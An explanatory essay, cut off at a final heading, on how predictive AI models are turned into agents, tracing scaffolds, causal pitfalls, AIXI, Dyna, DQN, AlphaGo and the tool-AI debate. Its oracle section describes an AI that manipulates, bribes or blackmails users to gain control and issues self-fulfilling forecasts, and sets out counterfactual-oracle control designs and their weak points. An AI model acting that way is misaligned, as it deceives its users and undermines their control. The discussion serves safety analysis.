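# How quickly predictive AI models are turned into goal-directed agents

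## What separates a predictor from an agent, and how to date the step between them

A predictor is an AI model that learns only to match data. It outputs probabilities or samples of what comes next or what is true. Examples include a weather model that estimates a 70% chance of rain and a language model that has just finished training on text, which continues a passage with likely next words. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal, and acts, as a chess program does when it plays a whole game to win. Conversion is the step of building a predictor into an agent, by any method, and engineers have been doing it for decades.

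The step from predictor to agent matters for safety because some researchers have proposed keeping powerful AI non-agentic, for instance as "tool AI", which computes or answers questions and leaves every action to people. A system that never acts has few opportunities to pursue a goal against its users, but anyone who has a predictor can try to add the parts that would make it an agent. The safety gained from a non-agentic design may therefore depend on how quickly and easily it can be converted.

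### A parcel, three routes and four lines of code

A courier firm might train a model on its delivery records to predict whether a parcel will arrive on time. For a given parcel, the model might estimate a 95% chance by the coast road, 80% by the motorway and 60% through town. If the program only prints these estimates, it is a tool, and a dispatcher decides which route to use. If it also picks the route with the highest estimate and sends the van that way, it has taken one action.

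Now let it repeat the step. Twenty minutes later the van nears a junction, the traffic feed reports an overturned lorry, and the new figures are 35% for staying on the coast road and 70% for cutting across to the motorway. The program turns the van. It goes on observing, comparing and redirecting until the parcel is at the door, and that makes it an agent. The model inside is the same as before. The addition looks like this:

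```
while not delivered():
    seen = read_position_and_traffic()
    best = max(routes, key=lambda r: chance_on_time(seen, r))
    send_van(best)
```

The predictor is the function `chance_on_time`. The rest is a scaffold, meaning ordinary code that feeds observations to a model, runs the model's outputs as actions, and repeats these steps.

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to the action it takes. For the van, "motorway in fog, coast road otherwise" is a policy, and it contains no forecast. A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from an observation and an action, such as where the van will be in ten minutes, and in what traffic, if it turns left here. Planning means choosing an action by comparing the predicted results of several candidate action sequences, so a program with a world model could compare several sequences of turns before making the first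 one. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. The program tries routes and earns a point for each parcel delivered on time, and training makes the choices that earned points more frequent.

Four lines is a simplification, but real scaffolds can be almost as simple. The SWE-agent team at Princeton and Stanford publishes a programming agent whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It passes a language model's output to a command line, appends the result to the running text and prompts the model for the next command. Using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that human annotators have checked. In 2024, the same team had put much of its effort into special tools and interfaces for the model. A year later, it found much of that unnecessary because the models had improved. SWE-bench now uses this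 simple loop to compare language models.

The programmer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This is the same design as the van program, except that it works with words instead of routes.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test in *Discovering Agents*. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy were its actions to affect the world differently. In their example, a mouse heads right because the cheese is usually there. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse learned of the change, it would head left. A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching at the same temperatures if it were wired to a cooler instead of a heater. Its designers would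 have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the RL training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, whose weights are frozen.

The van program passes the test to the extent that its forecasts stay accurate as the roads change. Neither the forecaster nor the loop would pass alone, because the forecaster doesn't choose anything and the loop has no information about where the roads lead.

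### What the predictor must supply

The loop works only if `chance_on_time` stays accurate when the program itself picks the route, and delivery records don't guarantee that. Suppose that half of all mornings were foggy, that the dispatchers always heard about the fog on the radio and used the coast road only in clear weather, and that nobody recorded the weather.

| Route | On time in the records | Clear mornings | Foggy mornings | If sent every morning |
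|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 95% | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Motorway | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Town | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

As a forecast of what happens when dispatchers choose, 95% is perfect. As a guide to action it is wrong by 25 points, and the program will pick the worse road every day. The two figures weight the weather differently. With *a* for the route and *w* for the weather:

- Prediction: P(on time | *a*) = Σ P(on time | *a*, *w*) · P(*w* | *a*) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.95
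- Action: P(on time | do(*a*)) = Σ P(on time | *a*, *w*) · P(*w*) = 0.95 × ½ + 0.45 × ½ = 0.70

The "do" marks an action that the system sets for itself, so the choice of road is no longer evidence about the weather. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one, and a model learns from the expert's games without seeing what the expert was told. When the model plays, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, because every box opened in its data held the prize. The correct probability is one half. The proposed remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions and only the world's responses as evidence, which requires knowing what causes what.

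Language models can go wrong in the same way. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that cannot identify the author of a research paper, outputs "Maxwell" as a guess, and then treats that guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author.

More data of the same kind does not help. The firm's records would look exactly the same if 90% of parcels sent by the coast road in fog arrived on time, and in that case the program would be right to use that road. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that, where there are hidden causes, different worlds can produce identical records and still respond differently to the same action. Its method assumes the worst case among the worlds that fit the data.

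Some decisions need only a forecast. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues contrast a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella with one who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so the first person only needs to know how likely rain is. The second needs to know whether the dance would cause rain.

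Predictive models can cause harm even when doctors, rather than software, make every decision. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital treats the wrong people. The untreated patients then die sooner, and the model separates long from short survivors even better than before. The forecast misleads the doctors because such models are built on the assumption that treatment decisions will not change, as *From algorithms to action* explains.

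The predictor must also be accurate about actions that are rare in the data. To do better than the decisions in its records, an agent has to do something the records do not show, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning policies from fixed datasets, treats this as the central difficulty. Picking the option with the highest predicted success rate makes the problem worse. Suppose the firm has sent five parcels by a back lane whose true on-time rate is 60%. There is an 8% chance that all five arrived on time, in which case a naive model predicts a rate of 100% and the loop chooses that lane. With twenty such lanes, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 80%. A dispatcher might discount a rate based on only five trips, but `max` compares the predicted rates without accounting for the number of trips behind them.

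A predictor with these problems can still be converted into an agent, but it will be a bad one. The fixes are often simple, such as recording the weather, or sending the van along the coast road in fog a few times and learning from the results.

### Four ways of conversion

The most direct way to turn a predictor into an agent is to have it act on its top prediction. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on 160,000 games of the board game Go to predict the next human move, which it did correctly 55% of the time. They then had it play the move it rated most probable, without looking ahead, and it beat GnuGo, an established Go program, in 97% of games. Such a system gets its goal from the players it imitates, who chose their moves in order to win, and how well it plays depends on how well they played. The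 network took the player's rank as an input. With the same weights, it won 68% of games against a fixed opponent when that input was set to a top amateur grade, and 49% when it was set to the lowest grade.

Planning through predicted futures relies more on the predictor's quality than imitating the people in the training data does. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video model trained on more than a million hours of footage. Its developers froze that model and trained a smaller network on top of it to predict the results of a robot's actions. The robot's controller uses these predictions to compare possible action sequences, carries out the start of the best one, then observes the result and replans. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the system used less than 62 hours of robot footage and controlled real robot arms without training on the particular tasks.

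A developer can also train a policy inside the predictor. In imagination training, the policy practises only on experience that a world model generates, not in the real environment. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recorded play and trained a policy within it. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game from recordings alone. It also did better than policies that copied the recorded players, so on this task practising inside the predictor worked better than acting on the top prediction. The weakness of this method is that a policy seeking reward will also find situations where the model wrongly predicts high reward.

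The remaining method is to keep training the predictor's own weights with RL. A card game from Douglas and colleagues illustrates what this adds. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart at the start wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, those who open with a diamond win only a quarter of their games, because most of them later choose a heart. A predictor trained on those players therefore gives the diamond a probability of 1/3 when asked for the opening move of a winning game. This prediction fits the data but makes for poor play, because after opening with a diamond the predictor would always choose the two more it needs to win. Each round of retraining on its own winning games doubles the odds of a diamond, so the probability rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues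 prove that this retraining converges to an optimal policy. They see the same mechanism in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the step that turns a raw language model into an assistant by rewarding the answers people prefer.

The methods differ in the access they require. Anyone who can read a model's outputs can act on them, but RL requires access to the model's weights or a developer willing to do the training. RL also produces a model that is no longer strictly a predictor, because reward, as well as data, now shapes its outputs.

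### Three milestones

A conversion's lag is the time from the predictor's publication or release to a stated milestone. The first demonstration is when someone shows the predictor driving an agent, however badly. Competitive use begins when the converted system matches or beats the best agents built in other ways. Routine deployment begins when the system does ordinary work outside research.

For the Go network, the lag to first demonstration was zero, since Maddison and colleagues reported the predictor and the player in the same paper. The network was not quite ready for competitive use. It could compete with some search programs at reduced settings, but at their stronger settings it won only 11% of its games against Pachi and 12.5% against Fuego.

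The lag after a single breakthrough can be weeks when measured to the first milestone and years when measured to the last, because each milestone requires something different. A demonstration requires the loop and one good run. A competitive system needs forecasts that stay accurate when it acts on them, often for actions that barely appear in the data. Ordinary work requires reliability, which falls as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it finishes a twenty-step job 36% of the time; at 99% per step the figure is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning, described the gap between a demonstration and ordinary work in *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!*, a letter from the time of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Ng wrote that a few lines of code give a "highly autonomous, moderately capable,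 and highly unreliable agent", and that hardly any of the commercially valuable agents of the day were built that way. They needed far more scaffolding, though Ng expected the need to shrink as models improved.

The starting date needs as much care as the end date. In 2008, Sutskever and Nair had a small network that predicted 34.6% of expert Go moves, which matched the best of its time, but it was too weak to play at any reasonable level. The time from predictor to decent player is six years if measured from that network, but zero if measured from the 2014 network, which could already play decently.

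## From theories of prediction and control to AlphaGo, 1964 to 2017

### An ideal predictor and an ideal agent

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, set out the theory of an ideal predictor in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). The predictor considers every computer program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Its forecast for the next symbol is a weighted average of what the programs print next. Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits that prints a 1 next and one of 13 bits that prints a 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the predictor gives the 1 a probability of 8/9. If the next symbol turns out to be a 0, the predictor discards the shorter program because it no longer fits the data.

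Solomonoff later proved that the expected squared errors in this method's forecasts add up to a finite total, even over an endless sequence, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Hutter restates this result in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). If the process behind the sequence takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 350, plus a constant. But no computer can run the predictor, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and no general method can identify them.

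Marcus Hutter's paper turned this predictor into an agent, called AIXI, by adding a reward and a search over actions. At each step k, AIXI takes an action a_k and then receives an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. This continues until a final step m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the decision rule in one line, which looks like this with the symbols spread out:

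```
a_k = argmax  Σ   ...  max  Σ    [r_k + ... + r_m]  ×  Σ  2^(−ℓ(q))
        a_k  o_k r_k   a_m  o_m r_m                      q
```

The last sum covers every program q that would output the observations and rewards from step 1 to step m if given AIXI's actions as input. These programs are the possible worlds, weighted as in Solomonoff's theory. The square bracket holds the total reward still to come in one possible future. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the world might do and select the best action at each step. AIXI therefore takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose well later and that simpler worlds are more likely.

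Suppose AIXI has one step left and two levers to choose from. Two programs fit its history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The left lever gives a reward of 1 only if the first program is correct, and the right lever gives a reward of 3 only if the second is. AIXI pulls the left lever because its expected reward is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the right. If the right lever's reward were 5, AIXI would pull that one instead, even though the probabilities of the two programs would be the same.

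AIXI never treats its own choices as evidence about the world, because the programs take AIXI's actions as inputs and do not predict them. Ortega and colleagues later proposed the same remedy for learned predictors. The predictor's guarantee does not carry over to the agent, however, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, whereas a forecaster sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. One bad action can also put the best outcomes out of the agent's reach. By 2012 Hutter regarded the theory of universal prediction as essentially complete, but still wanted stronger results for AIXI.

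The two papers are thirty-six years apart, or forty if the count starts in 1960, when Solomonoff first described the results at a conference, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*. Both ideas were available throughout that time, since the decision theory that Hutter added dates from the 1950s, and Hutter presents it as nothing new. Hutter attributes the delay to AI research turning to logic early on, and says that Solomonoff and others who favoured probabilities could not compete with the field's dominant figures, though Hutter calls this account a caricature. So two published ideas can go uncombined for decades when few people work on the subject.

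Neither Solomonoff's predictor nor AIXI can run, so they are weak evidence of how long it takes to turn a working predictor into an agent. Even Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI has to try every program up to a chosen length, and there are more than 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits. By 2011, a rough approximation of AIXI had learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, with no access to the rules. It replaced Solomonoff's predictor with one from data compression, and the exhaustive search with a sampling method that had recently succeeded in computer Go.

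### Early controllers with learned models

Control engineers had a practical reason to want predictions, since a controller that corrects only the current error can ruin the system it controls. *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* (Werbos, 1998) illustrates this with a fisherman who has a quota. After a small dip in the fish population, his catch falls short, so he fishes harder the next month and meets the quota. That leaves fewer fish, so he has to fish even harder the month after, and eventually the whole population dies.

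*Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence* describes Paul Werbos's solution, a controller made of three neural networks. A Model network predicts how the environment will change, a Critic network estimates the total future reward from a given state, and an Action network chooses what to do. To train the Action network, the program calculates how a small change in the action would alter the Model's prediction, and how that would alter the Critic's estimate. It then shifts the action in the direction that raises the estimate. For the fisherman, the Critic would assign a low value to a lake with few fish, which would count against fishing harder now.

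Werbos drew this design in a thesis proposal in 1971–72, but the thesis committee wanted a narrower topic. The design reached a wider audience with a paper in 1987. The first implementations came in 1993, and by 1998 such controllers had intercepted simulated missiles and kept simulated cars from skidding on ice. Only one published implementation used physical equipment, a ball balanced on a beam.

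Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990) is the clearest example of building a predictor first and an agent second. In one version, a model network first learns to predict the results of randomly chosen actions, including signals for "pain" and "pleasure". The program then freezes the model and trains a controller through it to reduce the pain. In the other version, both networks learn at once, which lets the model learn mainly about situations the controller encounters. This version risks a deadlock in which an error in the model leads the controller to settle on one action, so the model never gets data on the alternatives that would correct the error.

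Schmidhuber's students tested the approach on a cart that has to keep a pole upright. Before training, the pole fell after about 25 time steps. Within a few hundred trials, it sometimes stayed up for more than 1,000. But the best results came from giving the controller the exact equations of the cart and pole instead of a learned model. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990), Thrun, Möller and Linden used a chain of learned models to improve a proposed plan before running it. They tested the method on pole balancing and a robotics task.

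Richard Sutton's Dyna, from the same year, is an early form of imagination training, mixed with learning from real experience. Sutton sets out its loop in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*:

1. Decide whether the next step will be real or imagined.
2. If it is real, start from the current state. If it is imagined, pick a state.
3. Choose an action with the current policy.
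4. Get the next state and the reward, from the world if the step is real and from the world model if it is imagined.
5. After a real step, update the world model.
6. Move the estimated value of the starting state towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
7. Make the action more likely in that state if it turned out better than estimated, and less likely if it turned out worse.
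8. Start again.

Sutton tried this on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the goal. A program that learns from real steps alone needs many trips, because on each trip it learns the right move for just one more square, working back from the goal. Between real steps, Dyna uses imagined ones to learn the moves for the other squares. With 100 imagined steps for each real one, it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

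A learned model can also go out of date. In another test, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The original version of Dyna received almost no reward after that, while two versions based on a different learning rule, Q-learning, found the new path after about 800 steps. When Sutton instead opened a shortcut and left the old path clear, only the version that added a bonus to the reward for long-untried actions found it. The bonus was proportional to the square root of the time since the action was last tried. It caused occasional pointless detours, but nothing else would have corrected the model. The parcel firm had the same problem with roads its dispatchers seldom used.

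Werbos traces Dyna to 1987 conversations with Sutton about letting a controller learn offline by "dreaming". Sutton credits Werbos with the general idea of approximating dynamic programming, the standard method for finding the best sequence of decisions, but cites other researchers for the use of a world model.

All these systems stayed small because their learning methods could not handle larger problems. Sutton's programs kept a table with an entry for every state, which is easy for a maze with at most 54 squares but impossible for greyscale pictures of 84 by 84 pixels, because the number of possible pictures has about 17,000 digits. Neural networks avoid the table, but Werbos found that the simplest way of training the Critic was too slow even for moderately complex systems, and Schmidhuber considered the available methods impractical when an action's consequences come much later. Each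 researcher built the model and the agent together, so there was no lag between them, but larger problems had to wait a long time for networks that could learn from images or large boards.

### From photographs to Atari

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition network that predicted which of 1,000 labels belonged to a photograph. In that year's ImageNet competition, its top five predictions missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. About 14 months later, in December 2013, the London company DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score.

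DeepMind reused AlexNet's general design, in which small filters scan the whole image for patterns and deeper layers combine those patterns. It also used AlexNet's code for running the filters on graphics processors, and cropped the game screens to squares because the code required square images. DQN's network was far smaller than AlexNet and learned from scratch on game screens, without using AlexNet's weights.

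Unlike the photographs, the Atari screens had no human labels giving the right button to press, so DQN needed a new training target. Its network estimated a future score for each possible action, using the same Q-learning rule that Sutton had applied to mazes. The rule moved each estimate towards the points just earned plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. This training is unstable because the network learns partly from its own estimates and successive screens are almost identical, so DeepMind stored the last million steps and trained on random samples from them. The samples served a similar purpose to Dyna's simulated steps, but they were recordings, so they could not contain a model's errors.

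DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games DeepMind tried, and an expert human player on three, so it was already competitive when first demonstrated. It counts as the conversion of a predictive model into an agent only loosely, because AlexNet itself never controlled a game. The 14 months between AlexNet and DQN measure how quickly a technique moved from one branch of AI research to another.

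### Predicting expert moves in Go

In Go, by contrast, a network trained purely to predict moves could play without any change to its weights. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) lists several earlier move predictors that had failed to play well. One from 2003 predicted 25% of professional moves but consistently lost to the program GnuGo, and its developers concluded that a move predictor alone could not play a strong game. By 2013 the best predictor was right 41% of the time but was still not a strong player.

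Clark and Storkey's own network reached 44% and won most of its games against GnuGo. Their paper appeared in the same month as the one by Maddison and colleagues, who also compared their 12-layer network with smaller versions:

| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
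| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Raising accuracy by about ten points turned a very weak player into one that usually won. Someone who had tested only the smallest network might reasonably have agreed with the 2003 conclusion.

Clark and Storkey chose not to give their network the previous moves. Experts often reply close to the last stone, so a network that sees the last move can predict well by favoring nearby points. That habit might mislead the network when it plays, because it and its opponent make worse moves than experts do. Maddison and colleagues gave their network the recent moves anyway, and it still played better than Clark and Storkey's. Their network was also deeper, so the recent moves may still have hurt its play, but evidently not enough to make it the weaker player.

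### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo

The strongest Go programs of 2014 relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In each round, the program follows the moves that have done best so far, or that it has seldom tried, until it reaches a position outside the tree. It adds that position and estimates who will win from there, traditionally by playing the game to the end with random or quickly chosen moves. Then it updates the win rate of every move along the path. After thousands of rounds, the program uses these results to choose its move, often the one it has explored most.

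A move predictor helps a search by reducing the number of moves it has to consider. Maddison and colleagues found the expert's move among their network's top ten predictions 94% of the time. With 200 legal moves at each turn, there are 64 trillion ways to play the next six moves, but with ten there are only a million. The network was too slow to keep up with the search, taking 0.15 seconds to assess 128 positions while the search ran about 47,000 playouts a second. The search therefore continued without waiting and added the network's predictions when they arrived. The combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games.

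Several of the same researchers extended this work in DeepMind's AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes four trained components. A network trained on human games predicted 57.0% of expert moves, or 55.7% when it saw only the board and the move history. A much simpler predictor was right 24.2% of the time, but it needed 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds, so the program could use it to play games out to the end.

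For the third component, the researchers copied the large predictor and trained the copy with RL. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves from games it won and less likely to choose moves from games it lost. The trained copy beat the original predictor in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, whereas the network of Maddison and colleagues had won 11%. Much of that improvement came from changing the objective from matching human moves to winning.

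The fourth component, the value network, predicted who would win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it mostly memorised them, because neighbouring positions in a game are similar. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the RL policy play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. Training on these positions made the two errors nearly equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

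During a game, the search chose at each point the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the human-move predictor gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the weight of the second term. A move that experts would like gets tried early, but its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after that it has to earn its place through results. To judge a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's forecast with the result of one fast playout. This mixture won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two.

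The human-move predictor worked better in this formula than the stronger RL policy. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on a single best one. The RL policy was still useful for generating the games that trained the value network.

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version running on many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors, beat the single-machine version 77% of the time. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap, and many people had expected that to take at least another decade. Maddison and colleagues had published their predictor ten months before the match, so competitive use took at most that long. In March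 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned Go without using any human games. It started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. Its single neural network produced a probability for each move and a forecast of the winner, and a tree search used these to choose moves. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. As the network improved, the search chose better moves, which the network then learned from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

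For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Past a certain strength, matching human moves more closely no longer helped, because those moves were not the best available.

In December 2017, AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. It beat a leading program in each. Against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72.

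The line of agents thus began with a predictor of human moves, which later became unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero still relied on prediction, but their training targets came from their own search and games. This was possible because in board games, unlike most tasks, the final position shows clearly who won, and the rules serve as a perfect world model because they determine exactly what follows from each move. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model and so didn't need to be given the rules.

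## The argument over AI that only answers questions, 2011 to 2019

While DeepMind was turning predictors into game players, people also debated whether the most capable AI would need to act at all. Some expected it to advise humans and leave every action to them. Others expected someone to turn such a system into an agent almost immediately. Both views have implications for how quickly predictors become agents, so later events can test them.

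### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky was assessing the Singularity Institute for GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. The institute worked on "Friendly AI", meaning a superintelligent AI with goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky discussed it by phone on 10 May with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute, and they argued by email until 24 June. In the exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) considered a program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the best action. In outline it looks like this, with the line that would make it an agent added as a comment:

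```
best = max(actions, key=lambda a: score(predict(a, data)))
report(best)
# execute(best)
```

In May 2012, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* called the reporting version a "tool" and the executing version an "agent". Its main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. Misleading the driver would serve no purpose, because the program isn't built to bring about any particular journey.

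Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the last step, and so choose what that step would be. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across intellectual tasks, to be a tool by default. He argued that almost all existing software could run as a tool and usually did. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence involves listing and scoring actions before taking any of them.

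The survey of software was somewhat selective. It left out programs that act without asking, which people are less likely to notice. By 2012, a car's stability control could brake a wheel without the driver's approval, and trading programs bought shares faster than anyone could read a recommendation.

Tallinn's main objection was that a tool would not stay a tool, because someone could connect a "trivial 'master' program" that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried that action out. In Tallinn's example, the program repeatedly requested the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. When Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be easy, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". They disagreed much more about whether anyone would want to add one. Karnofsky wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting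 to any reasonable person", and that people give software control only once they are very confident that this is safe. Tallinn thought that competing groups would be under pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human.

Karnofsky thought a powerful tool could be dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including control of the world. This worried him more than the possibility that someone would run the tool in a loop and so turn it into an agent. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to get ahead of rivals would probably also ignore research on Friendly AI, so the remedy was security. Tallinn estimated a chance of under 10%, and probably under 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects and never help to build another kind of AGI.

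Karnofsky was confident partly because of how he expected people to build AGI. He thought a program could learn chess by trial and error because programmers know the rules, but that learning general intelligence this way would take a perfect simulation of the whole world. He expected people to work out the algorithm humans use to make predictions instead, and run it on better hardware. He added that existing chess programs were strong because of algorithms people had written. AlphaZero later taught itself chess from the rules alone, but that doesn't settle whether a program could learn general intelligence the same way.

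Karnofsky's position therefore implies a long gap between building a capable general predictor and using it as an agent, with safety testing in between, while Tallinn's implies a short gap that ends when somebody writes the loop. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described a third pattern from ordinary work. Once a script reliably gave the right answer, the administrator let it act with as little human input as possible, and learned from many errors how to do this without causing damage. If that is typical, people turn a predictor into an agent once they consider it reliable, and they judge reliability more by using the predictor than by formal safety tests.

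In the same comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that calling a design a tool does not make its mathematics much easier to get right, though he did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer.

### Why an oracle might manipulate its users

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, concluded that an "oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Answers affect the people who read them, so an oracle with a goal of its own could use its answers to bribe, blackmail or reassure its users until they gave it more control. Bostrom later added that an oracle might steer people towards easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict.

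Karnofsky complained that this literature assumed an agent trapped in a box, whereas a tool has no goal to pursue through its answers. The complaint is fair for a program like Google Maps, but it does not apply to a system rewarded when its answers come true. Suppose a company will earn 6 if nobody publishes a forecast. If people read a forecast, investors and customers respond, and the company earns 70% of that 6 plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 then leads to earnings of 7.8 and is wrong, while a forecast of 10.5 leads to earnings of exactly 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy should therefore publish 10.5, which comes true only because people read it. It might likewise cause a bank run by forecasting one.

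The first two figures come from Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, who proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive. It works as follows:

1. People ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody can see yet.
3. A random draw decides, with some small probability, whether to hide the answer for good. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
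4. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic scorer waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

In symbols, the reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)² that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The oracle gets nothing in any world where somebody reads its answer, so it cannot gain by persuading the reader. Its best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. For the company above, that is 6.

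Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero in erasures but not on published forecasts, since each company earned 30% more than the forecast once people had read it. This kind of error is sometimes desirable. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want a warning that proves false because they acted on it. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's own planning model.

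The original design has practical drawbacks. If one answer in every hundred is erased, the oracle learns from only that 1% of questions, and its users never see those answers. The automatic scorer must also be secure against manipulation. If people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first may take this into account and forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer. And an oracle can't predict whether a medical treatment will work unless somebody tests the treatment during erasures.

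That last requirement also shows how someone could turn the oracle into an agent. A developer could have a program carry out a proposed action during each erasure, which would train the oracle to predict the results of each action. At other times, the program could compare those predictions and take the action with the best predicted result. The design removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers but can't prevent them from using it to build an agent.

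Armstrong and O'Rourke also described a "low-bandwidth oracle", which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. The system must reward each answer separately, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful one. Splitting a question between two oracles carries the same risk. If each may send five bits, together they can send 1,024 different messages, and nobody has checked them all.

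The oracle literature predicts that systems trained on reward for their answers will learn to influence people whenever doing so increases that reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke thought that news aggregators already did this to a small degree by showing readers stories that reinforced their views. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still raises the problem of self-fulfilling advice. It adds that building one oracle would be evidence that others could be built, so a careful developer could not count on having the only one.

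### Would a tool recommend its own conversion?

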